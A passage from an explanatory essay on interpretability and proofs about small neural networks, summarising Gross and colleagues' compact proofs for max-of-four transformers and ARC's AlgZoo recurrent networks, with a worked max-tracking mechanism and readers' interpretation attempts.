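Such a check would have caught the false margin for aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ and the wrong signs in the Dyck-1 proof. It also requires an exact definition of the network, so someone would have had to work out why the aⁿbⁿ counter is 0 after the opening #. But it can't show whether the definition matches the network that someone ran, or whether the acceptance criterion is right.

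### How understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much an account of how a network works improves a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single layer with one attention head, which takes a weighted average over the four inputs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

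Gross and colleagues examined the model's weights and found that the attention head gives much more attention to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so an input of 40 gets over 400 times as much weight as an input of 35.

They used this account to write 102 proof strategies, each of which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guarantee. These are the averages over the 151 networks for three of the strategies:

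| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its parts and check combinations of up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the account of how the parts work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The 95.31% proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of checking every one. The last proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker. Other strategies of about the same length guaranteed anything from practically 0% to 67.5%, depending on how they handled the parts of the network that the account doesn't explain.

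The guarantee drops because the proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. The attention weights and the copying step each have small irregularities that mostly do little harm in the actual network. Unless the proof describes them, it has to allow for the case where they all push towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless" errors and say that the way the errors compound is a key obstacle to short proofs.

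Each of their proofs combines a theorem that holds for any network of this type with a calculation on the weights of one network. People need to prove the theorem just once, and a computer can repeat the calculation for all 151 networks. The counting results can have the same form. With El-Naggar and colleagues' theorem on linear units, for example, checking a unit takes two comparisons, one for its recurrent weight and one for its two steps.

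These transformers, however, have only about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can always try them all. A network for aⁿbⁿ has infinitely many, so understanding how it works makes a proof possible, not just shorter. The guarantees of Gross and colleagues also concern averages over inputs, whereas the theorems about counting cover every string. In a recurrent network, an unexplained error can enter at every symbol, so a worst-case bound may become useless as strings get longer. The evolved aⁿbⁿ network avoids this problem because its counter has no error.

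### Larger recurrent networks

Evidence from 2026 suggests that trained networks are already hard to understand at very small sizes. In January, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. It includes ReLU recurrent networks that read a short list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC's researchers have spent the most time on this family.

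| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's account of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC tests an account of a network by using it to estimate the network's accuracy from the weights. The estimate should be at least as precise as one obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions and used the fact that the network computes a linear function in each. The slopes of those functions gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this method soon becomes impractical.

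In the network with 432 weights, they found a small mechanism that has a proof by induction, much like the counters. If we round the weights to whole numbers, two of the units follow these rules, where x is the new input:

$$u_t = \max(0,\; u_{t-1} + v_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = \max(0,\; x_t - u_{t-1} - v_{t-1}).$$

The sum u + v is always the largest input so far, or 0 if none has been positive. At each step, u stores the previous maximum, and v stores the amount, if any, by which the new input exceeds it.

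| Input | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The researchers could explain three more units, for a total of 5 of the 16. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the researchers had no way to account for the errors from rounding the weights. They could build a 99% accurate network by hand with similar mechanisms, but it has 22 hidden units, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to those in the handmade one. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does.

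Readers on the forum LessWrong took up the challenge. One described four units fairly well in terms of the largest number so far, the second largest and how long ago the largest occurred, in a comment that begins *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*. Another found that removing almost any unit badly hurt the accuracy. Someone asked in a reply whether such an account could be used to estimate the accuracy from the weights. One reader then worked out which ReLU units are active at each step, which makes the rest of the calculation linear, but the posted results describe the network's behaviour without estimating its accuracy.

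This is only indirect evidence about counting networks, because ARC wants estimates of accuracy rather than proofs, and its lists have a fixed length. Size may matter less than how the weights are arranged. The hand-designed Dyck-2 network has 23 units and is still easy to follow, because each unit has a clear purpose. The evolved aⁿbⁿ network has only seven connections with simple weights, partly because the MDL objective penalised longer descriptions. Gradient descent applies no such penalty, so even a trained network with 16 units can be hard to explain.

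A trained counting network would also need more exact weights than ARC's networks do. Over ten numbers, a recurrent weight of 0.999 instead of 1 lowers the stored maximum by at most about 1%, which rarely changes the answer. A counter that has the same weight and tolerates an error of half a step fails on aⁿbⁿ at about n = 23. Someone who completely understood a trained network might therefore learn only the length at which it fails.
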